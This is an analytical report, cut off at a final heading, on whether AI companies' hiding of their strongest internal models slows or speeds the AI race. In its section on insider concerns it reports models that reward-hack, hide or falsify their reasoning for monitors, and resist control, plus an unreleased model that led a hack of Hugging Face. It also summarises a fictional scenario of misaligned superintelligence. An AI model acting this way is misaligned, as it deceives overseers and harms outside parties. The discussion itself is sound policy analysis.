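# Does Hiding the Most Capable AI Models Slow the AI Race or Speed It Up?

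## What AI companies hide, and from whom

AI companies use their strongest models internally for weeks or months before releasing them to the public, and some people propose keeping such models internal permanently. The question is whether this slows the race to build more powerful AI or speeds it up.

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the most capable AI systems. Each trains a large model at great expense, producing a very large file of numbers called the weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model. After training, the company tests the model and builds filters against misuse, then sells access. Its own staff usually start using the model well before customers do. A model that is available to staff but not to the public is called an internal model. The internal–public gap is how far the best internal model is ahead of the best public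 one, in time or in measured capability.

The delay is partly ordinary safety work and partly competitive. AI now does a growing share of the programming and research behind the next model, so a company that sells its best model also sells its rivals a research tool. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Ashwin Acharya and Oscar Delaney, AI Frontiers, August 2025) made this point. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, April 2025) had already gone further. It expected companies to cut back public release for competitive gain, and suggested that some models might only ever be used inside the company.

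In this report, a race is competition in which each side speeds up, spends more or takes more risk because of what it believes the other is doing. Secrecy affects those beliefs, but a rival who sees nothing may either relax or assume the worst. People who agree on most of the facts can therefore still disagree about whether secrecy slows the race or speeds it up.

### Level, method, weights

A company can hide a project's existence, what its system can do (the level), or how its engineers built the system (the method). It can also keep the weights private while disclosing everything else. Concealment here means keeping others from knowing how capable a company's best system is, so only hiding the project or the level counts. A company that announces a model and publishes its test scores but refuses to release it has not concealed the level.

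In practice, a company can reveal its AI's level of capability while hiding its methods. In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access to its internal systems much like an employee's, as Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, and published its answer in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, according to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential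 information that could accelerate other AI developers". Competitors therefore learned roughly how fast Anthropic was advancing, but much less about its methods.

A detailed account of what an AI system does will generally contain hints about how it works. METR noted that some of the redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted withheld.

A company can also disclose its AI's level of capability only vaguely. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described a large speed-up of its research from AI, but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below twofold and acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator. The two versions barely differ on the size of the speed-up, but a reader of the public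 one would have been more confident that it was below twofold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

A model's level of capability can become public even if the model is never released. Mills (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm* that in November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years, made using an unreleased research version of Claude. Outsiders could not use the model, but they learned one very impressive thing it could do.

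### Competitors, foreign states, the home government, the public

Competing companies, foreign states, the company's own government and the public would each use the same information differently, and a company can tell one without telling the others. When Anthropic redacted its risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, it let its technical employees read the missing passages and promised them to some outside reviewers. Stix and colleagues similarly recommend that companies, as a general practice, share what their internal systems can do, and how they guard those systems, with cleared staff and the relevant government agencies.

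The table shows the likely direct effect of each combination. These effects are tendencies, and the two sides of the argument disagree about how strong they are.

| The company hides | Competing companies | Foreign states | Its own government | The public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That the project exists | Have no cue to start a matching project | Search for signs and may guess wrongly in either direction | Cannot inspect it, help it or stop it | Cannot debate it |
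| The level | Lack proof that the goal is within reach, and lack a measure of how far behind they are | Plan on estimates, and face a shock if the estimates were low | Writes rules and prepares defences late | Workers, voters and investors adjust late |
| The method | Must find the recipe themselves | Gain more from spying | Must take some safety claims on trust | Notices little, though outside researchers lose a lot |
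| The weights | Cannot run or modify the model | Can get the whole system only by theft | Needs the company's help to test the model | Gets access on the company's terms, or none |

Withholding a model from the public can also hide it from the company's home government, because much AI law takes effect when a company releases a model. California's SB 53, for instance, requires large developers to publish a transparency report before they deploy a frontier model publicly, as *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026) points out, so a company can avoid that duty by keeping a model internal. Acharya and Delaney described American policymakers in 2025 as "flying blind" about what companies held internally. However, Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 legal texts from the United States and the European Union and found that in most of them, regulators could interpret "deploy" to cover internal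 use.

Whether a company can keep its models secret from foreign states depends more on its security than on what it intends to hide. Acharya and Delaney recount that in 2023 a hacker with no known government ties got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how its researchers design models, though not the model weights. METR warned in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that just storing a powerful model's weights could create an unacceptable risk of theft. Spies may still steal a model that a company withholds from its customers, which could leave a foreign intelligence service knowing more about it than the company's own public does.

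### What would make a race worse

People who argue over whether secrecy worsens the race often have different harms in mind. Some mean faster development or higher spending by companies and states. Others mean less safety work, in total or relative to the capability being added. Still others mean more hostility between the parties, up to sabotage or a preventive attack to stop a rival before it becomes stronger.

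A single policy, such as public release, can improve some of these and worsen others. *Beware delaying public deployment* says the biggest downside of releasing a model is plausibly that it speeds up other actors' AI research. Rivals can use the model in their own research or train their models on its outputs, which is called distillation. The essay still tentatively favours release, partly because it gives outside safety researchers better systems to study and better tools for studying them. The verdict depends on how much weight faster development and better safety work each get.

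Heavy security involves a similar trade-off. Acharya and Delaney expect that completely isolated networks would slow down the company that adopts them, but they worry that a company with weaker security would then reach the most powerful systems first. The effect of secrecy about how capable a company's models are might also change over time. It might hold down a rival state's spending for a year or two, then lead to more spending and much more hostility on discovery than early disclosure would have. A claim that secrecy slows the race therefore needs to specify how the race is measured and over what period.

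### The gap in 2026

Claude Mythos is the case with the clearest dates. *Beware delaying public deployment* reports that Anthropic put the first version into internal use on 24 February 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, describing it as the company's most capable model to date, with a "striking leap" on many benchmarks. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, and the model's hacking skills alarmed many people who could not use it. On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, according to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026).

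The model was released to the public 105 days after internal use began. For the first six weeks, outsiders had no published scores to judge it by. For the other nine, they knew its level fairly well but couldn't use it. Only the first six weeks can therefore provide evidence about the effects of concealment, while all fifteen weeks can provide evidence about the effects of withholding a model. Three days after the launch, the US government used export controls to force the model's withdrawal until 1 July, as Lawfare recounted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

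Weeks are a crude measure of the gap between internal and public models because the pace of improvement changes, so it helps to measure capability too. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026) recommends the index for studying trends because it remains informative after models get nearly everything right on individual benchmarks. Anthropic calculates its own version, the AECI, by the same method but adds its internal benchmarks (*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*). METR plotted public and internal Anthropic models on this scale, dating each internal model from the day most employees could use it. In *If it's not safe for the public* (2026), Brinton calculated the daily difference between the best internal and best public models from late February to late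 September. It averaged about 5 points, or 5.4 including the weeks when Fable was off the market.

Epoch AI estimated that progress at the frontier sped up in 2024 to about 15 points a year. At that pace, 5 points is four months of progress, which roughly matches the fifteen weeks. If Anthropic was moving twice as fast by 2026, as METR judged, 5 points is closer to two months. This conversion is rough because Anthropic's index and Epoch's public one are separate scales, and the size of a point on either depends on modelling choices. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 is not really the same increment as the step from 85 to 100. Brinton's figure also covers only one company, and nothing comparable is public for OpenAI or Google.

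Acharya and Delaney had already written in 2025 that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spent months inside the company before release, and that OpenAI was then holding back a model with gold-medal skill at competition mathematics. The 2026 data show that this gap can also hide a change in the speed of progress. The estimated speed-up is about 1.9 times when internal models are included. Mowshowitz observes that from public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress had otherwise kept its old rate, but the internal models contradict that interpretation.

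Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the gap between internal and public models to widen by default, because each week of delay means a larger difference in capability as progress accelerates. He suspects the delay will also lengthen, since a public release takes filters, legal work and arrangements with cloud providers, none of which helps a company build its next model. He also thinks the incentive to serve paying customers is weakening, citing an estimate in a leaked investor letter that Anthropic itself accounted for roughly a third of all Claude use, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year. He is forecasting from incentives, and customers still help pay for the computers, but the incentives he describes are real.

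### Models that some employees would never release

Mills reported in Axios in November 2026 that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates described systems far more powerful than anything on sale, which were difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. They attributed this partly to reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial, error and reward, because more capable models get better at cheating to collect the reward. Another cause, they said, is that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false version of it for their human monitors. Some insiders wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

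Mills's report is good evidence that the debate exists, but its sources are anonymous and Mills doesn't say how many employees share the view, so it is weak evidence of how opinion is divided. An Anthropic spokesperson replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and said the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models.

Some suggest that the top companies keep their strongest models internal and let outsiders benefit through products for business, science and mathematics. In the strictest version, a company would keep the weights of its best model in a heavily guarded facility, on computers with no connection to any outside network, and few people would be cleared to enter. The model would do research there and generate training data for smaller, weaker models, and the company would sell only those. Rivals could still distil from the products,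 but they would be copying the weaker models.

Building such a place would be hard. A 2024 framework from the research organisation RAND grades AI security from level 1, enough to deter hobby hackers, to level 5, meant to hold off the most elite attackers with measures comparable to those around nuclear weapons. Acharya and Delaney report that Google described Gemini 2.5 as in line with level 2, and they consider level 5 prohibitively expensive for any single company. Stronger security also wouldn't answer the Anthropic spokesperson's objection, since the model would still be doing research inside the facility.

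The facility would hide the weights and most of the method, but the company would still have to decide how much to reveal about the model's capabilities. It could publish the sealed model's test scores, show them only to its government, or say nothing and let competitors guess from the weaker products on sale.

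## The case that hiding the best models slows rivals

People who favour hiding a company's best model give four reasons. A visible success shows rivals that an approach works. It also draws money and political attention to the whole field. If the company sells access, rivals can study the model and copy some of its abilities. And a visible lead may frighten rivals into speeding up.

Keeping a model off the market prevents most copying. It does much less about the other three, because those depend on what outsiders know, and outsiders still learn what the model can do if the company publishes its test scores. For example, Claude Mythos Preview was hard to copy while it stayed off the market, but Anthropic's announcement gave rivals as much proof and caused as much alarm as test scores can.

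### Doubt about whether an approach works

A company has to pay for a research direction before it knows whether it will work. Suppose a rival thinks an approach has a 30% chance of success, that success would be worth 100, and that trying would cost 40. Its expected gain is 0.3 × 100 − 40 = −10, so it stays out. Then the leader shows a working system. The rival raises its estimate to 90%, allowing for the chance that it fails to reproduce the result. Its expected gain is now 0.9 × 100 − 40 = 50, so it enters, even though the leader has shared no explanation or code. This is called the demonstration effect, and the standard example is the first atomic bombs.

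A rival enters if its estimated chance of success is higher than the cost divided by the prize, which is 40% here. A rival that already put its chance at 80% expected to gain 40 and would have entered anyway. The demonstration raises its expected gain to 50 but doesn't change its decision. Hiding the success only keeps out rivals whose estimates were below 40%, so the argument depends on how doubtful rivals are.

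A leader's silence can also affect whether a rival near the break-even point enters. Suppose the rival thinks an approach has a 50% chance of working, and that if it works, the leader had an even chance of succeeding by now. If leaders always announce their successes, the rival hears of one a quarter of the time. The rest of the time it hears nothing, lowers its estimate to 33%, expects to lose about 7, and stays out. If leaders habitually hide their successes, the rival learns nothing from silence, so it stays at 50%, expects to gain 10, and enters every time. Hiding therefore works best on rivals who don't expect it. By 2026 the whole industry knew that companies had better models internally than they had released, so a quiet few months were only weak evidence that an approach had failed.

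Forum writers who debate release policy add that news of a success gives away most of the secret when there is an obvious way to attempt the task and the only open question is whether it will work. If the leader needed a clever trick, the news only prompts hundreds of capable people to look for it.

### Money and political attention

A public success also changes what investors, ministers and job-seekers do, and they are often less well informed than a rival's engineers. In February 2023, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used his blog Cold Takes to ask AI companies to avoid "hype and acceleration", which could leave less time to prepare for the main risks.

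Anthropic once acted on something like this view. According to its *Core views on AI safety* (2023), it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress, and it aimed to be careful about demonstrations even when it published nothing. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began offering Claude to outsiders once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. That timing fits the demonstration argument, since a model only slightly better than the public ones shows little that is new.

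Forum writers who discussed the decision ranked a developer's options by how much each speeds up the field. From least to most, the options were not building the model, building it in complete secrecy, building it and letting competitors find out, showing it off in public demonstrations, and selling it amid the publicity. One writer suspected, without much confidence, that word of Claude had reached OpenAI's staff and helped prompt ChatGPT. If so, Anthropic gave up the commercial benefits of releasing Claude and got only part of the benefit of secrecy. Another thought that training the strongest models and not releasing them would have been a good plan if there had been less excitement about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. With so much excitement, this writer thought, rivals were going to try the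 same things anyway.

One forum writer considered it plausible that making AI look a year more advanced brings later progress forward by about half a year. Publicity can speed up investment, but people still need time to build chips and learn the field. The estimate is a guess, but the reasoning behind it is sound, and it suggests that staying silent for a month delays progress by less than a month. Some opponents of secrecy accept that disclosure can have this effect. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* argues that publishing what models can and cannot do significantly reduces risk, even though it may increase investment in AI.

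### Copying a model that is on sale

If a company sells access to its best model, rivals can distil it or use it in their own research, and so benefit from the money the company spent on every earlier generation. The company can prevent this by never selling access to that model.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, says Chinese developers have world-class talent but have stayed close to American ones by exploiting loopholes in US chip export controls and distilling American models on a large scale. Anthropic puts the American lead at several months at least, and thinks closing both routes could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic sells these models and would gain from the restrictions it recommends, so its figures deserve some caution. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, also recommends that several federal agencies help the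 industry counter distillation by adversaries. Companies can also make copying harder while still selling their models, as OpenAI did when it hid the full reasoning of its o1 model from users.

Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that withholding a model delays only those who have no other way to get something equivalent. The paper is mainly about misuse of downloadable models, but the same reasoning applies to well-funded competitors. In Commey's model, each actor has several independent routes to a substitute, including its own research, theft, distillation and another developer's release. Each route has a rate, roughly the chance per year that it succeeds, and the average wait is one divided by the sum of the rates.

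Suppose a rival would need two years on average to catch up working alone, a rate of 0.5 a year, and one year by distilling the leader's public model, a rate of 1. With both routes open, the rates add up to 1.5 and the average wait is eight months. If the leader takes its model off the market, the wait becomes two years, so withholding delays the rival by sixteen months. Now suppose another company also sells a comparable model that the rival can distil just as quickly. The wait is a little under five months if the leader sells its model and eight months if it doesn't, so withholding adds only about three months. A company that withholds alone, while its competitors keep selling models nearly as good, should expect a delay closer to three months than sixteen.

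Hiding a model also delays some groups more than others. Commey's baseline assumes that sophisticated adversaries take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, while scattered defenders take about 1.43 years. This ordering is plausible because a foreign intelligence service has more ways to get a substitute than a volunteer who maintains security software. The best-funded rival, which a company most wants to slow, is probably among the least affected.

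### A lead that nobody sees

Rivals who believe they are close behind may feel they can take some care. If they learn that they are far behind, they may demand emergency funding, drop safety work or, if they are states, consider sabotage. If they never learn of the lead, they have no reason to do any of this.

After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted an automatic Gatling gun. Anthropic quotes the remark as evidence that the United States should press its advantage. The remark also supports the case for concealment, because the analyst was reacting to the announcement of a model that the public couldn't use. But one analyst's remark is at best weak evidence of what the Chinese government thought or did.

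Hiding a model keeps rivals calm only while the secret holds. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (AI Futures Project, 2025) explains that its author once thought announcing AGI milestones would make rivals race harder, but later concluded that rivals would be racing about as hard as they could regardless, and that the Chinese government would find out what was happening even if the American public did not. If that is right, secrecy would mainly keep a company's fellow citizens uninformed, while failing to hide its progress from the rival government whose alarm matters most.

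### How far the advocates go

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the most developed version of the case in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He focuses on what a leader could do with its lead. He argues that if developers share their code and scientific ideas, little separates them except computing power and data, and more of them end up near the front. In such a close race, the leader may be unable to take precautions without losing its lead. Suppose that making a finished system safe takes another six months. Any team that does the work might be overtaken by one that skips it. Or suppose the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. Only a leader with a large margin could accept that handicap, and only for a while. The more developers there are near the front, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

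A simple calculation by Bostrom shows how secrecy about methods widens the gaps between competitors. Suppose building the system takes several key ideas, and one person working alone has a 22% chance of finding any given idea in the time available. Ten people working together then have about a 92% chance. If only one idea is missing and the rest are public, the group is about four times as likely to finish as the lone researcher. If three ideas are needed and everyone must find all of them independently, the group is about 71 times as likely to finish, which is the unrounded ratio cubed. Bostrom calls the model too simple to be realistic, but it gives a reason to expect closed methods to favour large, well-staffed developers and leave fewer competitors near the front.

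The argument assumes that the leader uses its advantage to improve safety. The leader could just as well use it to go faster, or to stay ahead for commercial reasons, in which case secrecy would slow rivals without making anyone more careful.

Bostrom's case for hiding how a model is made is much stronger than his case for hiding how capable it is. He thinks openness about capabilities has "a mixed effect". It helps society plan, lets governments see when they need to step in, and could direct more money to safety when the risks are real. But in a model he built with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman, developers take more risks when they know each other's progress. He also expects openness to have only a modest effect on the overall speed of progress, and he thinks the right policy may change over time. Early openness has little downside, because ideas published long before the critical period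 would have spread by then anyway, and a project could close later. By that reasoning, the case for secrecy is stronger in 2026 than it was in 2017. However, a developer that keeps the option of closing can't credibly promise to share the benefits, which is one of the things that might persuade rivals not to rush.

Proponents of sealed facilities make the narrower claim that sealing helps prevent theft of model weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) describes how to reach the fifth of RAND's security levels. It puts the most sensitive models in "Weight Enclaves", isolated networks that each sit inside a single facility with only a narrow, guarded link to the outside. Engineers could still send in code and users could still query the models, but staff would have to carry any transfer above a set size limit on encrypted physical media. Lower-risk models could run outside. IFP similarly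 recommends that defence and intelligence agencies agree on guidelines against weight theft and test them in a government facility. In Commey's terms, a sealed facility closes the theft route and, if the company sells only weaker models, the most direct form of distillation. Rivals can still do their own research and distil other companies' models, and if the company announces what is inside, the seal does nothing about doubt or alarm.

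Better security might even give rivals a new reason to race, according to *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*. If a loser can steal the winner's weights, winning is worth less and losing does less harm. Good security reverses both effects. In the earlier example, the rival with a 30% chance of success stayed out because it lost nothing by doing so. Suppose that weights are now impossible to steal, and that the rival would lose 50 if left without the technology. If it stays out, it loses 50. If it enters, it loses an average of 10 from the attempt and 35 from the 70% chance of being left without the technology, for a total of 45. Entering is now the better choice, even though nobody has demonstrated anything.

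### Whether rivals still have doubts

The main objection is that the big AI companies and the governments behind them are already convinced without a demonstration. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) reports that industry leaders, including Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, were openly talking about the arrival of AGI in September 2026. Developers have also known for years that models improve predictably with more computing power and data, so they can forecast much of a competitor's progress without seeing it. The followers seem to be held back by a shortage of chips rather than by doubt. Anthropic says that Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors, and that leading Chinese developers name the chip shortage as a chief constraint. In the worked example, these rivals are at 80% or higher and have already entered, and a demonstration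 can't do much to raise the spending of a company that is already buying every chip it can get.

Defenders of secrecy reply that a company certain AGI is coming may still not know which methods will reach it, or how soon. The 30% in the example is a belief about one way of training models. Knowing which approach works matters most to a rival short of chips, because finding better algorithms takes many experiments and, as Anthropic notes, a great deal of computing. A detailed demonstration often contains clues about which direction works, and these let such a rival skip failed experiments.

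Timing can matter even to a rival that has no doubt about the method. Suppose it is 80% sure of winning the prize of 100 and discounts future money at 10% a year, so that 110 next year is worth 100 today. If it expects success in ten years, the payoff is worth about 31 now, which is less than the cost of 40, so it waits. If a competitor's success persuades it that two years is enough, the payoff is worth about 66, and it starts at once.

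This reply is right in principle, but it is hard to know how much it matters. There is little public evidence of what researchers privately think about particular methods, and their executives' public talk about AGI is a poor guide. The top few companies probably have little doubt left about the broad approach and more about specific techniques. If so, hiding methods and preventing copying would slow them more than hiding how good a model is. Hiding capability might matter more for governments and companies that have not yet spent heavily, since some of them may not yet think entering is worthwhile.

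## The case that hiding the best models makes the race worse

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who leads a small research group called the AI Futures Project, changed his mind about announcing AGI milestones. In his 2025 post, he argues that concealment does no good, because rivals will race hard and Beijing will find out whatever the leader does. He also argues that it does harm, because it leaves a handful of insiders to make decisions that affect everyone.

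These claims need separate evidence, and to some extent they conflict. If rivals are already going as fast as they can, a leader can't speed them up by hiding its progress or by announcing it. Kokotajlo mostly thinks they are, and the harms he describes concern safety and power more than speed. Brinton, however, writes that the lag between internal and public models "heats up the AI arms race unnecessarily", which makes sense only if rivals would otherwise go slower.

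### Rivals who find out anyway

Kokotajlo's main precedent is the wartime atomic bomb project, which was kept secret from the US Congress more successfully than from the Soviet Union. For the present day, he relies partly on security staff at major AI companies, who are quoted in *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027* as believing that the Chinese government had probably already penetrated their systems and could take whatever it really wanted. The quotation is second-hand and the staff are anonymous, but their belief is consistent with the 2023 break-in at OpenAI.

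If the experts are right, the downsides of openness are also smaller than they appear. Kokotajlo thinks company leaders and officials tend to exaggerate them. A company could publish its internal test scores and its safety case, an evidence-based argument that the system won't do serious harm. He thinks Beijing would mostly learn from the scores what its spies had already reported, and that the safety arguments wouldn't help anyone race faster.

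This reasoning works less well for competing companies. One commenter on the post doubted that American companies spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, and thought disclosure could speed up a lot of other developers. Another replied that people in the industry and their investors probably already know roughly what is happening. Neither offered data. Gossip probably spreads news of how capable a model is more easily than how to train it, since training takes far more detail to explain. Hiding a model's capabilities therefore probably does little to keep them secret from the top few companies or a state with good spies, but it should work much better on the public and most governments.

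### When rivals have to guess

Suppose a follower can't tell whether the leader is two months or a year ahead. It could launch a crash programme, but would lose 20 through spending and skipped safety work. If the lead is two months, the programme is a waste, because ordinary work will keep the follower in contention. If the lead is a year, the follower loses 100 unless it launches the programme.

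Suppose the follower puts the chance of a year-long lead at 30%. It would lose 30 on average by doing nothing, so it launches the programme every time, even though the leader is only two months ahead in 70% of cases. If the leader published its true level, the follower would launch only in the 30% of cases where the lead is a year. Hiding can therefore make a rival race harder with no change in the actual lead.

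The result reverses if the follower's suspicion is only 10%. The expected loss from doing nothing is then 10, so the follower never launches the programme, while an honest announcement would trigger it one time in ten. In this example, hiding makes the race worse when the follower's suspicion is above 20% and better when it is below. The threshold falls as the stakes rise. With 1,000 at stake, hiding makes the race worse once suspicion is just over 2%. People who expect the winner to take everything therefore have the most reason to worry about guesswork. But they also have to allow that a two-month lead might be enough to win, in which case announcing it would not calm anyone.

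By late 2026, rivals had good reason to be suspicious. Mills collected anonymous accounts of unreleased models, which would give a rival cause to worry without showing how far behind it was. Rivals can allow for a steady delay fairly easily. If a company usually releases its models fifteen weeks late, a competitor can assume the company is about fifteen weeks ahead of its latest product. An unpredictable delay leaves more room for fear, and Patel expects the delay to grow.

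Hiding the best models also gives more influence to people who benefit from alarm, because outsiders have to guess what the models can do. A Pentagon memorandum of January 2026 mentioned "the AI arms race" in an instruction about system architecture, as though the existence of a race were settled. Singh (2026) argues in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* that nobody outside the AI companies can measure who is winning, so the numbers come from people who profit from them. Published internal scores would at least give sceptics something to check, though they might not change anyone's mind at the Pentagon, which has other reasons to want AI.

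Withholding a model also makes winning more valuable, even if everyone knows how good the model is. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race?* gives an example in which Google DeepMind's model is excellent at science and mediocre at coding, while Anthropic's is very good at coding. Anthropic can use its coding model to build a new model that beats DeepMind's at science. If DeepMind's researchers could use the same coding model, they could combine it with their own scientific data and stay ahead. Without such access, each company has to automate its own research or lose to one that does. Anthropic guarded this kind of advantage in August 2025, when it cut off OpenAI's access to its models because OpenAI staff were using its coding tool shortly before GPT-5 launched.

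The essay proposes making companies share their internal models with competitors' researchers, but concedes that this would probably speed up overall progress at first by letting lagging companies back into the race. Companies would also still want strong coding models because customers pay for them. Sharing would therefore weaken one reason to race but help more companies compete.

### Promises from a company with a hidden lead

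Bostrom argues for secrecy on the grounds that a large lead lets the leader take precautions, but how much that helps depends on how long the precautions take. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, argues that making the risk very small would require many years of slower progress, and that the American lead over China is far shorter than that. Even the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes tighter controls could secure would be too short. A secret lead might be long enough if safety takes an extra six months, but if it takes five years, countries have to agree to slow down together, as Kokotajlo also concludes.

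Hiding models makes it harder for companies to agree to a freeze on new ones. A rival can't tell whether a company has stopped developing models or is continuing in secret. The rival may also distrust an offer to freeze, because a company with a much stronger model in reserve loses little and keeps its lead.

Outsiders can misjudge even sincere restraint. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, while other research continued. It also said it would try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. The AI Futures Project's modelling suggests that the shorter wait could have the larger effect. The six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate, while the 14-day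 wait would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress. These are one group's forecasts, but they suggest that a foreign government could badly misread a company's promise if it didn't know how the company uses its internal models.

### What a few dozen people would decide

Kokotajlo expects the leaders of an AGI project to keep it secret for months while they use the AGI to build more powerful systems. By AGI he means a system at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task. He thinks the leaders would fear a public backlash, competitors racing harder, and an order to slow down or stop. They would probably tell the White House, because a president who heard about the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, while one who already knew would see the whistleblower as a traitor. Officials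 would then be reluctant to consult many outside experts, since each one could leak.

In that situation, a few dozen people would have to judge whether the system was trustworthy. Kokotajlo thinks they would most likely judge wrongly and end up with a superhuman system whose goals were not the ones they intended. He estimates that publishing the safety case and letting outside researchers study the models would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem. That range is a guess, but it is hard to dispute that more people could check the models if more people knew about them.

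Such a project might well stay hidden. If AI did most of the research, fewer people would need to know about the project than knew about Dragonfly and Maven, two Google projects that became public controversies after employees objected. Satellites can photograph data centres, but a data centre serving customers looks much like one running automated researchers. An employee who raised the alarm would also have to convince a public that has heard many exaggerated claims about AI.

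The AI Futures Project argues in *Beware delaying public deployment* that safety checks before public release come too late, because the dangerous step is using a model for research inside the company, where it shapes the goals of its successors. In its scenario AI 2027, an internal system automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a superintelligence with the wrong goals. By December, the company and the government defer to that superintelligence. Nobody acts effectively, because only the company and a few senior officials see the rapid progress as it happens, and public models are months behind. The scenario is fiction, so it shows that this sequence of events is coherent but not that it is likely.

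Patel makes a similar argument about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better ones. If a company's monitoring can't reliably catch a model helping a customer build a bioweapon, he says, it can't be trusted to catch a swarm of AI agents corrupting the training data for the next model. He wants companies to release a model publicly before using it to build its successor. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, found the essay very convincing but doubted that a trouble-free public release would be strong evidence that a model is safe to do AI research. That doubt seems right, because customers use a model differently from a company that gives it control of a training run.

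Secrecy could also remove one of the few outside pressures on AI companies to slow down. Competition may make it hard for a company to slow down alone, but a government could slow all of its companies at once if it saw a reason to. Patel expects AI to start completely automating some white-collar jobs within a year or two, and he thinks each new release could then provoke a backlash. Companies could avoid that backlash by continuing their research in secret.

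More public attention wouldn't necessarily produce caution, though, since it can also bring money and demands to beat other countries. One commenter on Kokotajlo's post estimated a 2% to 20% chance that public pressure would do more harm than good to safety spending, and thought it hard to judge in advance.

### How a delay becomes a shock

Patel points out that the same delay hides more capability as progress speeds up. If models gain 15 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a three-month gap hides 3.75 points. At double that pace, it would hide 7.5 points, and a six-month gap would hide 15, a full year of progress at the old rate. In 2025, Kokotajlo guessed that three to nine months typically passed between a capability first existing and a public announcement. At double the pace, that delay would hide as much progress as 6 to 18 months did at the earlier speed.

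The premise that the pace has risen is well supported for Anthropic, where METR's central estimate was a doubling. Amodei, who runs Anthropic and could see its internal models, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly the summer of that year. METR's estimate concerned well-specified tasks, as Brinsa notes, so the gap may have grown less for work that is harder to define and score.

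If delays grow longer, as Patel forecasts, the gap would widen further. In a passage that AdamYedidia quotes with approval, Patel cites another figure from the leaked investor letter, that more than 70% of Anthropic's computing power goes to training, experiments and the company's own use of Claude. He infers that such companies are in effect automating AI research and happen to serve customers along the way, and expects that one day they won't need customers to keep going.

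Hiding models creates a shock when the delay before release suddenly ends. If the public always gets each model exactly three months late, it sees the same steady improvement that the company's staff saw, three months later. Suppose progress is running at 30 points a year, or about 2.5 points a month. If a leak reveals the current internal level, outsiders learn about three months of progress, or 7.5 points, in a day. Something similar happens if a company releases nothing for a long time and then puts its best model on sale. A sudden discovery that a rival is much stronger than expected is called strategic surprise, and it gives competitors a reason to act drastically before they have had time to check the facts.

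Outsiders have already learned something about the abilities of internal models from safety incidents. Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible for some of the industry's most shocking incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race?*, an OpenAI model intended only for research led that attack.

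The AI Futures Project acknowledges that if companies kept their public models well behind the frontier, defenders with early access to stronger ones might be able to fix weaknesses before criminals had the same tools. The group thinks this might be the best strategy against misuse in the near and medium term. But it would be expensive and require sustained discipline. If public models then jumped forward anyway, society would be less prepared than if they had improved gradually.

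### What disclosure gives away

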